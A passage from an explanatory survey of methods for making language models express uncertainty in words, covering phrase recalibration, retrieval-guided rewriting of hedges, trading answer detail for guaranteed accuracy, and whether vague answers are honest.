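| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
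| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Calibration improved a lot, but the corrected phrases are barely more informative than the constant report. Like recalibrating numbers, the method doesn't separate the wrong "likely" answers from the right ones. Replacing the phrase in only some answers doesn't help, because the method selects those answers at random.

Wang and colleagues took the meanings of the 12 phrases from GPT-4o and found that these gave better calibration than meanings from a survey of people. But a phrase calibrated to GPT-4o's meaning can still mislead a user who understands it in the ordinary way.

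Replacing one phrase with another also ignores the rest of the sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem raised earlier in this section, that correcting a confidence score leaves the wording unchanged. Its system estimates a confidence score for the answer, corrects it with Platt scaling, and looks up the five hedging expressions closest to the corrected score. A language model then rewrites the answer using these expressions as a guide.

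In tests on five open-weight models, rewriting reduced the text's calibration error by 50% on MMLU, 59% on a reading test and 45% on TruthfulQA when the confidence came from agreement among samples. It still reduced the error by 30% to 62% with a correction fitted on one benchmark and used on another. Telling the model to hedge worked much less well.

Three small language models stood in for human readers of the rewritten answers in these tests, and the same three had rated the expressions in the system's lexicon. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings from another study, but the results may still overstate how well the rewritten text would inform people. Their second measure, which they call faithfulness, is how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. It compares the wording with the outcome, not with the model's own information.

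### Trading detail for accuracy

A speaker who is unsure of a date can also name the decade without hedging. Jiang and colleagues turn this into a procedure.

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the largest group and add the others in order of similarity. For example, if the most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common.
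3. At each stage, have a language model write a statement that covers the answers included so far and excludes the others.
4. On marked questions, find how many of the 100 samples a statement must cover for the statements to reach a chosen accuracy, with a statistical guarantee.
5. For a new question, return the most specific statement that covers at least that many samples.

Suppose someone asks when a composer died, and the model's samples support the following statements.

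| Statement | Samples covered | Days it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| on 12 March 1962 | 31 | 1 |
| in March 1962 | 40 | 31 |
| in 1962 | 58 | 365 |
| in the 1960s | 86 | 3,653 |
| in the 20th century | 100 | 36,525 |

If the marked questions show that a statement must cover 80 samples to meet the target, the layer outputs "in the 1960s". The count of 86 isn't the probability that this answer is right, which is why step 4 needs marked answers. The answer spans more than 3,600 days instead of one, which is precise enough for sorting composers by period but too vague for writing an obituary.

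Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and on questions typed into Google. Accuracy rose as the statements became vaguer, and on new questions it stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, the small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right. But GPT-4o gave specific answers, while the grader for the vaguer statements accepted any correct generalization. Under its instructions, "Something" is acceptable when the right answer is "Lion". A layer that answered "something" or "somebody" every time would therefore score close to 100%, just as an empty answer satisfies a conformal filter.

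*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) defines a measure of information alongside accuracy, so that an evaluator can see how much information is lost with each gain in accuracy. The right amount of detail also varies from question to question. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to choose this amount, using agreement among their samples and whether they recognise answers shown to them. For three smaller models, this worked better than the best fixed level of detail on the kinds of question used in training.

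### Is a vague statement honest?

"He died in the 1960s" is honest if the model's information supports the decade about as strongly as a plain assertion suggests. But the sentence doesn't show whether that information favours 1962 or supports every year of the decade equally. Readers may also assume that a speaker gives the most precise answer available, and conclude that the model has no information about the exact year.

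Rewriting can also turn a model's uncertainty into a false claim about the world. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence and gave it the claim that the Japanese film director Tadashi Imai died in 1999. He died in 1991. At the middle level, the model wrote that he died between the 1960s and 2000, which is true, but "in the 1990s" would also have been true and much more useful. At the highest level, it wrote that the date of his death is uncertain or not specifically known. That is false because the date is on record, whereas "I don't know when he died" would have been an honest statement of the model's own uncertainty.

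Another rewrite changed a birth date of 8 May 1994 into a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The new claim doesn't follow from the original, so the rewrite adds an error instead of removing detail. A layer could catch such cases without an answer key by checking that the original claim implies the vaguer one. This check would also reject the sentence about Imai's death, but it would accept replacing "Lion" with "something".

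A fuller report would combine both kinds of caution, as in "He died in the 1960s, most likely in 1962", which gives the reader a safe range and the model's best guess. Each part needs its own calibration, because grading the model's answers about decades doesn't show how often it gets the year right.
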